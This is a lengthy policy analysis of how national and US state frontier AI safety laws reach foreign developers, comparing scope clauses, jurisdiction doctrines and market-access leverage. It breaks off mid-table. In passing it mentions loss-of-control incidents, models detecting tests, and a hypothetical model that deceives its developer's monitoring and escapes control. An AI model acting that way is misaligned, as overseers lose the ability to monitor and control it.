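# Regulatory arbitrage and the reach of national AI safety requirements

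## Safety requirements and the borders they meet

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging where or how an activity takes place so that a stricter rule no longer applies to it. Online casinos, for example, take bets from people in countries where the business is illegal. In AI policy, the concern is with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, which most laws define by the amount of computation used to train them. A few companies, mainly American and Chinese, build these models, and people almost everywhere use them. Governments have begun to regulate them, or to draft laws to do so, because a capable enough model might help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid, or might escape human control.

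Laws are strongest on the territory of the government that made them, and a frontier AI developer has unusual freedom to choose where it operates. It can train a model in one country and sell access to it in another. It can also publish the model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work, so that anyone can download and run it. Whether one country, or a single US state, can bind such a developer depends first on what the rule demands, because a duty to publish a document gives a company very different reasons to leave than a duty to prove a model safe.

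### Proof of safety and disclosure

An affirmative safety requirement makes the developer show that a model is acceptably safe, instead of making the regulator show that it is dangerous. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the regulator choose the categories of risk and set a ceiling for each, and that the developer present evidence that its activities stay below them. One precedent it cites is nuclear power, where the designer of an American reactor must show that core damage would happen less often than once in 10,000 years. For AI, the paper suggests illustrative ceilings of 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons, 1 in 100,000 for widespread loss of control, and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. Unlike the reactor figure, these ceilings have no time period, so a regulator would have to add one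 before anybody could comply.

Wasil and colleagues sort technical evidence by its source. Behavioural evidence is what testers observe in a model's outputs, including when they try hard to make it misbehave. Cognitive evidence concerns the computations inside the model, and developmental evidence concerns how the developer trained it. They add operational evidence, such as information security and readiness for emergencies. In 2024 much of this evidence was weak. Models could sometimes detect that they were being tested, and research on model internals had produced nothing that would meaningfully strengthen a safety case. It is hard to see how anyone could have defended a figure like 1 in 100,000 with this evidence.

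A regulator can test the outputs of any model on sale in its country, but the model's internals and training records stay with the developer, perhaps on another continent. The regulator will probably see them only if the developer wants something from it or fears what it might do.

A disclosure duty is much lighter. The developer must typically publish or report a safety framework (its own plan for assessing and containing severe risks), test results and serious incidents. It may then release the model, even if the report is alarming. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, includes such a duty. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Trahan, developers would publish a report on a model's capabilities, intended uses and risk assessments before or when they deploy it. Americans for Responsible Innovation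 (2026) and a coalition of other groups told Senate leaders in September that transparency would keep falling short without binding standards set by the government rather than the companies. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, records the opposing worry that burdensome requirements would slow innovation or weaken American competitiveness.

An intermediate approach requires the developer to submit a model for government testing but does not let the testers stop its release. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), criticises an OpenAI blueprint of this type. It argues that the requirement's effectiveness depends on the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, which would have to keep pace with every frontier release. A proof requirement has the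 same weakness, because it needs competent reviewers to read the proof.

A foreign developer that submits nothing cannot legally sell its model where the law requires proof before sale. If the law requires disclosure instead, the missing report is a violation, but an official must pursue it across a border while the model stays on the market.

### The acts that trigger a rule

A legislature can attach a duty to a model's training, the developer's internal use of it, its release, or its sale. Training rules apply before or during the computation that produces the model. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains that the July FRONTIER Act would have let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders suspending or restricting a developer's training as well as deployment. The bill would also have made large developers report catastrophic risks arising during internal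 use, when a company's own staff and systems work with a model that no customer has seen. A 2025 bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal applied to release. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes its ban on deploying an advanced system in interstate or foreign commerce until the system met safety criteria under a Department of Energy testing programme. A rule on sale, or market-access condition, is narrower than a rule on release, because a developer can release weights publicly without selling anything.

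These acts are tied to territory in different ways. Training happens in a data centre, and internal use happens wherever the company keeps its staff and servers. A sale happens at least partly where the customer is. Publishing weights has hardly any location. A country with many customers and no laboratories therefore has leverage over sales but very little over training. Some of the danger, however, arises before a model is sold. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signatories complain of loss-of-control incidents with models that no company had yet released, and a condition on sale would have come too late for those.

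Google Books, the search company's project to digitise libraries, shows what can go wrong when a rule attaches to an act that can be moved to another country. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold recount in *AI regulation* that Google scanned the books in the United States, where it successfully pleaded fair use, a defence in American copyright law. Europeans could use the finished service, but European copyright liability would have attached to the scanning, which took place outside Europe. Lancieri and colleagues compare the scanning to training a model and the display of snippets to deploying it. If European law had attached liability to the snippets, scanning the books elsewhere would not have helped Google avoid it.

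### Making a rule and enforcing it

Lawyers distinguish the power to prescribe, or make rules for someone, from the power to enforce those rules. A parliament can pass a statute declaring that its safety law covers every developer on Earth. To enforce that law, it needs officials who can fine a company, seize its property, block its service or arrest its managers, and those officials cannot act inside another country without that country's consent. Lancieri and colleagues give this as one reason most regulation starts out local, because at home a government has a monopoly on force and has agencies and staff who can find out what is happening.

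Extraterritorial application extends a state's power to prescribe law to people or conduct outside its territory. Competition law is the standard example. American and European authorities once pursued only violations on their own soil, but as international cartels grew, they adopted an "effects-based" approach, which lets them punish a price-fixing agreement made anywhere if it raised prices at home. Congress similarly extended the reach of US law after a federal appeals court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in European data centres. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires US-based companies to hand over data under a warrant or subpoena, wherever the data is stored.

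The CLOUD Act seems to show how a state's power to make law and its power to enforce it work together, though it is sometimes taken as proof that a state can legislate across borders at will. The statute covers a server in Europe, but an American court can easily enforce it against the company that controls the server. It would achieve much less against a firm with no American office, assets or customers.

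### How developers can respond

A developer that objects to a strict rule can relocate. Lancieri and colleagues define this "evasion" as moving an activity to a jurisdiction with lighter rules while still hoping to supply customers in the original one, as Google did with its scanners.

A company that escapes a country's rules by withdrawing also gives up that market. In an article for the website ProMarket, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold cite Google's exit from China over censorship law. As a milder example, they mention that Apple and Meta have held back some of their newest AI models from Europe, or released them there late, and blamed unclear law.

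A company can also stay where it is and change how the law classifies its activity. It might split itself into smaller entities or train a model just under the size at which the law begins to apply. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) studies such moves under the European Union's AI Act and calls them "avoision", a blend of avoidance and evasion. The Act also covers providers outside the EU and requires them to appoint an authorised representative, a person or firm in the EU that answers to regulators on their behalf. Some scholars read those provisions as an attempt to make relocation pointless, but *Red Teaming AI Policy* argues that similar opportunities for arbitrage remain.

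Publishing weights from abroad is the response that fits older regulation least well. A developer outside the country posts the files, people inside download them, and the model then runs on the users' own machines. Regulators may have no sale to forbid or account to close, and the copies remain even if the developer later regrets the release. The developer may also earn nothing from those users, which makes threatening to shut it out of the market much less effective.

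### The three-step game

Lancieri and colleagues describe most of these moves as a single game in the economist's sense, in which each player chooses by anticipating what the other will do next. A government first decides whether to regulate some conduct on its own territory. The company then complies, withdraws or evades. If it evades, the government either tolerates the loss or extends the reach of its law, as with the CLOUD Act, and the sequence may repeat.

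The company compares the cost of complying with the cost of supplying the market from abroad, which varies enormously with the product. A car has to come through a port, where officials can seize it, whereas a digital service costs almost nothing to copy and arrives over the internet, so evasion is far cheaper for digital firms. Lancieri and colleagues nevertheless judge evasion to be relatively rare. Part of their explanation is that companies anticipate the government's response, and there is little point in paying to relocate if the law will follow.

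Within one country the game can end in four ways:

- The government does not regulate, because it sees little harm or thinks policing evasion would cost more than it gained.
- Companies comply, because evasion is expensive or because they expect the government to block it.
- Some companies comply and others evade, and the government puts up with the result.
- Companies leave the market.

A company that relocates can bring jobs and exports to its new host country, which gives that country a reason to keep its rules light. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Ireland, which has a history of low taxes and light regulation for technology firms, with the costs falling on other EU members. When governments extend their laws abroad, companies face overlapping and often conflicting duties that they cannot escape by moving. The result may be a patchwork of local regimes, harmonised rules, a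 "Brussels effect" (companies adopt one strict jurisdiction's standard everywhere because separate versions cost too much), or fragmentation, with separate products for separate blocs. For AI, Lancieri and colleagues expect mostly fragmentation with occasional bursts of cooperation, since the stakes are too high for countries to let a foreign jurisdiction dominate.

This verbal model draws its support from copyright, competition law, privacy and cloud computing, and nobody has tested it on how AI developers respond to safety rules. It also treats a developer's withdrawal as a kind of success, in which the country keeps its citizens safe but goes without the product. That is true for a privacy violation, but not for a pathogen that someone designs with a model that was never on sale in the country where people fall ill. For the most serious risks on the list from Wasil and colleagues, a developer's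 departure can leave the regulating country just as exposed as before, with less influence over the developer.

Strict and lax jurisdictions can also swap places quickly. In the ProMarket article, Lancieri and colleagues read a presidential order of January 2025 as a signal that the United States would be the permissive jurisdiction, and perhaps as an invitation for companies to move there. Within eighteen months, a company that had moved might have been waiting for the US government's permission to launch.

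### Where the burden lies in December 2026

Most frontier AI law in force deals with disclosure. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws that mainly require it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus, in the states and internationally, around implementing and publishing safety frameworks. Companies' reactions to these laws are weak evidence of how they would react to a proof requirement, which could block a release.

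The closest thing to a proof requirement in operation is an informal American practice that no statute created. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to submit frontier models for voluntary review. *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in Bloomberg Government, gives the review period as 30 days. The order expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, describes what followed. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to remove two of the developer Anthropic's models from public access. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The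 administration reportedly completed its framework in August and declined to publish it.

The Center for American Progress is an advocacy group and a harsh critic of this administration, but *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) shares its reading, describing a proposed licensing law as in effect formalising the administration's current approach. Under that approach, developers wait for approval without a public threshold to meet. In August, five Democratic senators complained that the standards for judging a model's national security risk were opaque (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2026).

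Six companies signed an accord with the White House in September, which Duball classes as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The signatories have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

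Congress has three serious bills before it but has passed none. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department with an evaluation regime and let the government block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. By contrast, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that would displace state AI laws, impose a duty of care and include a blocking power.

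The revised FRONTIER Act places the lightest requirements on developers. It relies on independent verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards, so a developer would not have to meet a government threshold before releasing a model. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, also uses independent verifiers but would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This amounts to a licensing requirement, with the burden on the applicant.

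The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer, goes further. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models against government standards before internal and external deployment, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. CAISI could also hold developers to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development, which would again regulate the training stage. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Maloy, the only Republican sponsor, says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, that developers "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide use. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the other duties would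 begin eighteen months later, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the draft's biggest problem.

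## Which developers the laws say they cover

These duties bind only developers within the law's scope clause, which defines the developers, models and acts the law covers. Legislators can base a frontier AI law's scope on where the model is trained, where it is offered, where its effects occur, or who the developer is. Two laws with nearly identical duties can therefore treat the same foreign laboratory quite differently.

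The EU and South Korean laws go further than the American disclosure laws by adding duties to manage risk, but none of these laws requires proof of safety before release. A legislature could require such proof using the same territorial wording, and the requirement would cover the same companies.

### The territorial wording

Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act covers providers (roughly, developers) that place general-purpose AI models on the market "in the Union", regardless of where they are based or where they trained the models. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even if it is free. For AI systems, the products built around models, Article 2 also covers foreign providers and deployers if a system's output "is used in the Union".

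The output rule extends the Act's reach only for systems. The duties to assess and mitigate systemic risk fall on providers of models, and whether the Act covers those providers still depends on whether they place a model on the Union market. Recital 22 in the preamble refers to output *intended* for use in the Union, but the article does not include that condition.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has the plainest effects clause. Article 4 applies the law to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea, even without a sale. Operators of systems above a compute threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life and report the results to the government.

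By contrast, the definitions in California's SB 53, as reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, contain no territorial words. A frontier developer is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of," a frontier model, and to deploy a model is to make it available to "a third party". Neither the developer nor the third party has to be in California, so a company in Seoul that trained a frontier model fits the definition as written, even if it has never had a Californian customer. CSIS notes that an earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have put duties on compute providers as well as developers. SB 53 leaves out the duties on compute providers, which would have applied to a Californian data centre even if its customer was foreign.

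New York adopted most of California's text, but section 1425 of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* limits the act to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". This condition applies to each model separately, so a company may have duties for one model and none for another. The condition is also easy to meet. If an engineer in Brooklyn works remotely on a training run in Texas, the resulting model was arguably developed partly in New York.

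"Operating" is harder to interpret. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* paraphrases the clause with "operated", which suggests that somebody must run the model in New York. But "operating" could also cover a model on a server in Virginia that answers a New Yorker's question.

The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), also has a market-access condition. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, so it is easy to complete. The version that lawmakers passed in June 2025 was stricter. It barred a developer from releasing any model it judged unreasonably risky, but the governor's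 amendments removed that ban, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

In July 2026 Illinois became the third state with such a law and the first to require annual outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the same filing condition as New York's law but no general scope clause. The phrase "in whole or in part in this State" limits only the filing requirement, so the duties to publish a safety framework, report incidents and hire an auditor have no territorial limit.

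Law firms already disagree about what this means. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) treats the Act as covering a developer only if it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model at least partly in Illinois, which in effect extends the filing section's limit to the whole statute. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* treats a developer as subject to the law of California, New York or Illinois if people in that state can use its models. A literal reader could give the Act a wider reach than either firm does, because the legislators wrote a territorial limit into one section and could have written it into the others. But the Act is not drafted carefully enough for this argument to carry much weight. The penalty for failing to file omits the words "in whole or in part" and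 refers to a "large frontier model", a term the Act never defines.

New York and Illinois both let a developer comply with an equivalent federal rule instead, once the state agency has designated one. New York allows this for incident reports and Illinois for its whole Act. Neither state makes the same allowance for foreign law, so a company's reports to the EU don't count toward its duties in either state.

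The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would add a national clause, defining a frontier developer as "an entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a frontier model or started to. The model must also be "made available or used" in such commerce, and deploying it means making it available there. American drafters use this wording because Congress's power to regulate business comes from the Commerce Clause of the Constitution. The wording shows that Congress may pass the bill, but it does less to settle which foreign conduct the bill covers.

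LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records the bill's introduction on 23 July and its referral to two House committees. In August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of its sponsors, sought to add a provision on containing models, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. Containment matters most before release, when the commerce formula is weakest. The House has been slow to act on AI bills in general, and by mid-September none of the eleven that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the floor, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The FRONTIER Act has since been revised, so the July text is best read as an example of how Congress might write such a clause.

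| Law or bill | Operative territorial words | What triggers coverage | Main duties on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models placed on the market "in the Union"; system output "used in the Union" | Place of offer; for systems, also the place where people use the output | Risk assessment, mitigation, documentation |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Acts abroad that affect the Korean market or users | Place of effect | Risk management, reporting |
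| California SB 53 | None in the definitions | Identity of the developer | Disclosure |
| New York RAISE Act | "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State" | Place of training, offer or operation | Disclosure, filing |
| Illinois SB 315 | "in whole or in part in this State", for the filing only | Identity of the developer; for the filing, place of training, offer or operation | Disclosure, filing, audit |
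| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" | Identity of the developer plus a link to US commerce | Disclosure, audit |

Where harm occurs hardly matters under the American texts. All four define catastrophic risk by a number of deaths or injuries or an amount of damage, wherever the victims are. A report under California's law must therefore cover a risk that would affect only people in India. The EU's definition of systemic risk, by contrast, includes a significant impact on the Union market.

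### The effects doctrine

International law leaves governments considerable freedom to write broad scope clauses. The classic case is the *Lotus* judgment of 1927. A French steamer had sunk a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight people, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch. The Permanent Court of International Justice found that Turkey had broken no rule of international law, reasoning that states could generally apply their laws to acts abroad unless a specific rule forbade it.

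Later practice requires a real connection to the state applying its law. One accepted connection is an effect within that state, the kind competition authorities rely on. In the *Alcoa* case of 1945, an American appeals court applied US law to a foreign cartel because its members had intended to affect US imports and had done so. In *Hartford Fire* (1993), the Supreme Court required a substantial effect. The EU's Court of Justice adopted a similar test in *Intel* (2017), which requires foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the Union.

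Selling a model to people in a country easily passes these tests, but an unreleased model in a foreign data centre is a much harder case. An economist can estimate how much a cartel raises prices, whereas a dangerous model may have no effect until it causes a disaster. A government could argue that exposing its population to a serious risk is already an effect. Critics could reply that the same reasoning would let every state regulate every reactor and virus laboratory on Earth. No international court has ruled on the argument for AI, and the question would arise first under the South Korean clause, which depends on an act abroad "affecting" Korea.

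### The presumption against extraterritoriality

American courts also presume that Congress legislates only for the United States unless a statute clearly indicates otherwise. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), Australian investors sued an Australian bank in New York over shares they had bought in Australia, alleging that the bank's mortgage subsidiary in Florida had manipulated its figures. The Supreme Court ruled against them because the securities law covered only transactions on American exchanges and other domestic purchases and sales. The Court also held that the general reference to foreign commerce in the law's definition of interstate commerce did not overcome the presumption, a holding that bears directly on the FRONTIER Act.

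*RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016) set out the two-step method. A court first looks for a clear, affirmative sign that the statute applies abroad. If it finds none, it identifies the statute's "focus", the conduct that Congress was trying to regulate, and checks whether that conduct took place in the United States. The Court tightened the second step in *Abitron v. Hetronic* (2023), a trademark case in which the location of the infringing use in commerce determined whether the statute applied.

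Under this method the July FRONTIER Act probably fails the first step. Its phrase "an entity operating in ... foreign commerce" describes the company itself and so covers foreign companies, but a foreign company can be subject to a statute without all its foreign conduct being subject to it. The outcome would then depend on the statute's focus. If the focus is the offering of models, applying the law to a Chinese company that sells to Americans is a domestic application. If the focus is the safety of development, the relevant conduct happened in China and the law may not apply to it.

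Congress could remove the doubt with one sentence, as it did in the statute against material support for terrorist organisations, which provides for extraterritorial federal jurisdiction over the offence.

State courts also have presumptions against applying state laws outside the state, which matter for California and Illinois because their AI laws do not specify their territorial reach. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), the California Supreme Court declined to apply the state's unfair competition law to work done by non-residents in other states. In *Avery v. State Farm* (2005), the Illinois Supreme Court limited a consumer fraud statute to transactions occurring "primarily and substantially" in Illinois. Both decisions favour something like Latham & Watkins' narrow reading over a literal one.

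### State laws after the pork case

The Commerce Clause gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts infer from it that states may not interfere too much with that trade even when Congress has not acted, a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. Businesses had long hoped to use this doctrine against any state law that in practice controlled conduct outside the state.

*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) ended most of that hope. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork that Californians eat comes from other states, so the burden of changing the pens fell on farmers elsewhere. The producers asked for an almost automatic rule against state laws that control commerce outside the state, and the Court unanimously refused. It explained that its older cases were about states favouring their own businesses,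 and that California treated its own farmers no better than those in other states.

A state law requiring proof of safety before a model is sold in the state would be much like the pork law. Both would set a condition for selling in the state, and out-of-state sellers would remain free not to sell there.

Challengers could still raise two objections. First, the Court distinguished an older case about a law that directly regulated transactions between people with no connection to the state, and SB 53, taken literally, could do the same. MultiState suggests that New York's scope clause, which California lacks, could help protect the RAISE Act from a dormant Commerce Clause challenge. Second, courts may still strike down a law whose burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. Six justices preserved this balancing test in the pork case, although the producers lost under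 it. A duty to post a document online would probably pass the test easily. A state veto that delayed a release nationwide would be much more vulnerable, particularly if companies could show that a separate version for one state was impractical.

A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to CSIS. Congress could settle the matter more simply, because a valid federal statute can displace state law. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the June 2026 draft of what became the FRONTIER Act would have blocked, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate model development, but not state rules on offering and using AI products. Of the terms that set the reach of New York's law, "developed" would have been the most exposed. But many duties concern both developing a model and offering it, such as preparing a report before release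 on how the model was trained.

### Four hard cases

In the cases below, "home" means the territory of the government whose law is at issue. No court has decided any of these cases, so the answers are the most natural readings of the texts.

| Law or bill | Trained abroad, sold at home | Trained abroad, used only inside the company | Weights uploaded abroad, downloaded at home | Trained at home, sold only abroad |
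|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Probably not | Probably | No |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Yes | Unclear | Probably | Probably |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Unclear | Probably | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes | Only with some development or operation in New York | Probably; filing unclear | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Unclear | Probably; filing unclear | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |

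#### Trained abroad and sold at home

Every law covers this developer wherever it trains its models, but it is less clear which duties apply to what happens abroad. Suppose a Chinese company sells a model in New York and then briefly loses control of it in a data centre near Beijing, because the model has deceived the company's monitoring in a way that shows a much greater catastrophic risk. The RAISE Act requires a report within 72 hours of any critical safety incident "pertaining to" one of the developer's frontier models. The scope clause covers the model because the company offers it in New York, so the company would have to report the incident wherever it happened. The incident would also meet the definition in the July FRONTIER Act, but the company could invoke the presumption and argue that nothing relevant had occurred in the United States.

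#### Trained abroad and used only inside the company

The EU AI Act's duties for models depend on placing the model on the Union market. A company that keeps its strongest model for internal use, perhaps to write code or design the next model, has not done that. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

Under Recital 97, the Act treats a model as on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system on the market, unless the model is used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights. Some lawyers might infer that internal use that is essential to a product sold in Europe counts as placing the model on the market. A laboratory would answer that the recital concerns models inside marketed systems, and that a recital cannot create a duty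 that the articles do not contain.

New York's law applies only if someone in the state works on or uses the model. If staff in a Manhattan office use it, for example, the model is operating partly in the state, and a large developer must send the regulator summaries, normally every three months, of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

California and Illinois also require such summaries, but without a territorial limit. If a developer has no presence or customers in either state, the state presumptions and the surviving dormant Commerce Clause objection probably keep the laws from applying, despite their literal text. A company that sells an older model in California while keeping a newer one in Singapore is harder to exempt, because its framework has to cover "the large frontier developer's frontier models", and that phrase does not exclude the model in Singapore.

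South Korea would have to show that an internal act abroad affects its market or users, which would be hard to do before an accident if the model has no users in Korea. The FRONTIER Act would cover the model if the company used it "in interstate or foreign commerce". Using it to design goods for export to the United States might qualify, but the Supreme Court held in *Circuit City v. Adams* (2001) that "in commerce" is narrower than "affecting commerce", the phrase Congress uses when it intends to exercise its full power over commerce. The Act probably would not cover a foreign laboratory doing research for itself.

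#### Weights uploaded abroad and downloaded at home

Publishing a model's weights fits the American definitions of deployment well, since those definitions include making a model available for "use, modification, copying". It is much less clear where the deployment happens. The developer could argue that it acted only where it uploaded the files, and the regulator could argue that a model is available wherever people can get it.

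New York may not need to win this argument, because its scope clause depends on whether the *model* is operating in the state. A New Yorker who downloads the weights and runs them at home appears to satisfy that clause, which could put the developer under the transparency and reporting duties. The filing condition, however, applies only if the developer itself develops, deploys or operates the model in New York, so a developer could owe the state a safety framework without having to register. A court might well find this result too odd, or too unfair to a developer with no other tie to the state, and require some deliberate act directed at New York.

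Under the Illinois law, the location problem arises only for the filing, because the other duties have no territorial limit. The law also excludes from deployment any access given mainly for "researching" a model, a word that the California and New York exclusions don't use. A foreign laboratory that privately sent weights to a university in Chicago for study would therefore not have deployed the model under Illinois law.

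The July text of the FRONTIER Act gives "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification, so its drafters clearly had weights in mind. But a court following *Abitron* would have to decide whether the relevant conduct was the upload abroad or the weights' availability in the United States.

Recital 97 of the EU's AI Act lists direct download among the ways of placing a model on the market, and a free release counts if it is part of a commercial activity. A company that publishes weights to win customers for its paid service probably meets that condition. A hobbyist or a university may not, and the Act's open-source exemption frees some covered developers from certain duties. A developer can also try to exclude Europe through its licence. Under European Commission guidelines of July 2025, another company becomes the model's provider if it builds the model into a product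 for the EU market after the developer has clearly excluded distribution and use there. South Korea's clause has no comparable commercial condition, and Korean users running the model would be good evidence of an effect in South Korea.

#### Trained at home and sold only abroad

The EU and the United States differ most when a developer trains a model at home and offers it only abroad. A laboratory in Paris that trains a frontier model and offers it only to customers in America has not placed it on the Union market, so the EU's duties on models do not apply, even though the data centre, the staff and perhaps the danger are in France. The AI Act could still apply to systems built on the model if Europeans used those systems' output.

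The RAISE Act would cover the same laboratory in New York because it had developed the model there. The laboratory would also have to publish a transparency report before releasing the model to customers in Europe, since a "third party" can be anywhere. The result is the same in California because of the developer's identity, and in Illinois because of its identity plus the filing condition. Under the FRONTIER Act, exports from the United States are a standard example of foreign commerce, and the training is domestic conduct, so the presumption does not prevent the Act from applying. South Korea's Article 4 concerns acts abroad, but a company operating in Korea is probably subject to the Act without it.

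American export controls can also stop such a sale, and they can depend on who the customer is. According to CSIS, the June directive against two of Anthropic's models blocked access for people who were not US citizens. Under a citizenship test, a foreign engineer living in San Francisco can lose access while an American in Paris keeps it.

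## Access to the market as the regulator's lever

A government that cannot send inspectors into a foreign laboratory still controls its own market. If it bans the sale of frontier models that lack safety evidence its regulator accepts, a foreign developer must either provide that evidence or give up sales in that country. Delay hurts the developer, because its new model earns nothing there until the regulator accepts the evidence. This condition affects only the companies that want to sell in that market, unlike trade sanctions, which affect a whole country.

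The legal scholar Anu Bradford, whose 2020 book *The Brussels Effect* is the standard account of this power, uses human rights to illustrate its limits. The EU has the will and the capacity to promote them, yet has had little success exporting them to North Africa and the Middle East. Officials can easily turn away a product that breaks EU rules, but that does little to help them police people who never enter the European market. An AI company that keeps its best model for internal use is similarly hard to reach.

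### How one market's rules spread

The political scientist David Vogel coined the term "California Effect" in 1995 for the spread of one state's strict rules to others. His main example was car emissions. In 1970 Congress let California set tighter limits than the rest of the country. In 1990 Congress tightened the national limits to match California's, and by 1994 twelve eastern states wanted to adopt California's newer, even stricter limits.

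Scholars call the effect *de jure* when other governments copy a rule, and *de facto* when companies voluntarily apply the strict rule everywhere. For example, California requires a warning on products containing chemicals that cause cancer or birth defects. People far from California see the label because a manufacturer may find it cheaper to label everything than to separate the goods bound for that state. Only the de facto effect can extend a safety condition to countries that never pass their own law.

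Bradford gives five conditions for it, which Josephson, in *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence*, summarises:

- The market is large compared with the alternatives, so that leaving it is expensive.
- The regulator has the expertise and resources to write workable rules, detect violations and punish them.
- The jurisdiction has the political will to set stricter standards than others do.
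- The target of the rule is inelastic, meaning that nobody can escape the rule by moving the target elsewhere. Hazardous waste fails this test because producers can ship it to a country with laxer rules.
- The product or conduct is non-divisible, meaning that a company can't easily follow one standard in the strict market and another elsewhere.

The last condition can hold for legal, technical or economic reasons. Two companies cannot merge in America and stay separate in Europe, so a single regulator's veto stops the merger everywhere. Google cannot reliably tell which of its users are European, so it adjusted its data practices worldwide. In other cases a company could make separate versions for different markets but would lose economies of scale.

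### The conditions applied to AI

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied this theory to the EU's draft AI Act. They estimated that the EU accounts for at least 15% of the world AI market, based on its share of AI spending (about 20%), the software market (22%) and world output (15%). These are rough proxies, and they predate the boom in chatbots.

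In their model, a company facing a strict new rule decides whether to stay in the market and, if it stays, whether to sell the compliant product elsewhere too. A laxer version might bring in more revenue outside the EU and save some ongoing compliance costs, but the company would have to build and maintain it separately and get it through other countries' rules. A Brussels Effect occurs if these extra costs exceed the extra revenue and the savings combined.

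Much therefore depends on whether compliance is a one-off cost or grows with the number of customers. Siegmann and Anderljung contrast software, which is expensive to develop and cheap to distribute, with content moderation, for which Facebook reportedly employed 15,000 to 35,000 people. Safety evidence for a frontier model is closer to software, because once a developer has tested the model and written up the results for one regulator, selling the same model in another fifty countries costs almost nothing.

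Siegmann and Anderljung expected parts of the Act to have a de facto effect, particularly rules on products such as medical devices. They also thought it likely for some of the large general-purpose models, depending partly on whether compliance would require changes to a model's initial training. Lancieri and colleagues expect fragmentation instead, but they give a recent example of the effect from hardware, Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C chargers after the EU required it.

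The early evidence is thin. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI companies around the world still use the vocabulary of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in their privacy policies, but that the policies show little sign of the AI Act's influence. Only Mistral, a French company, referred to the Act explicitly. Privacy policies are an odd place to look for the effects of a safety rule, however, because a developer could change its testing without changing its policy.

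Josephson, writing in 2022, asked the same question about three rules that California might adopt, and put a probability on a de facto effect for each:

| Possible Californian rule | Probability | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Safety features for models trained on Californians' personal data | About 80% | Developers can't find and remove Californians' data from text collected across the internet; retraining is expensive; California already has a privacy agency |
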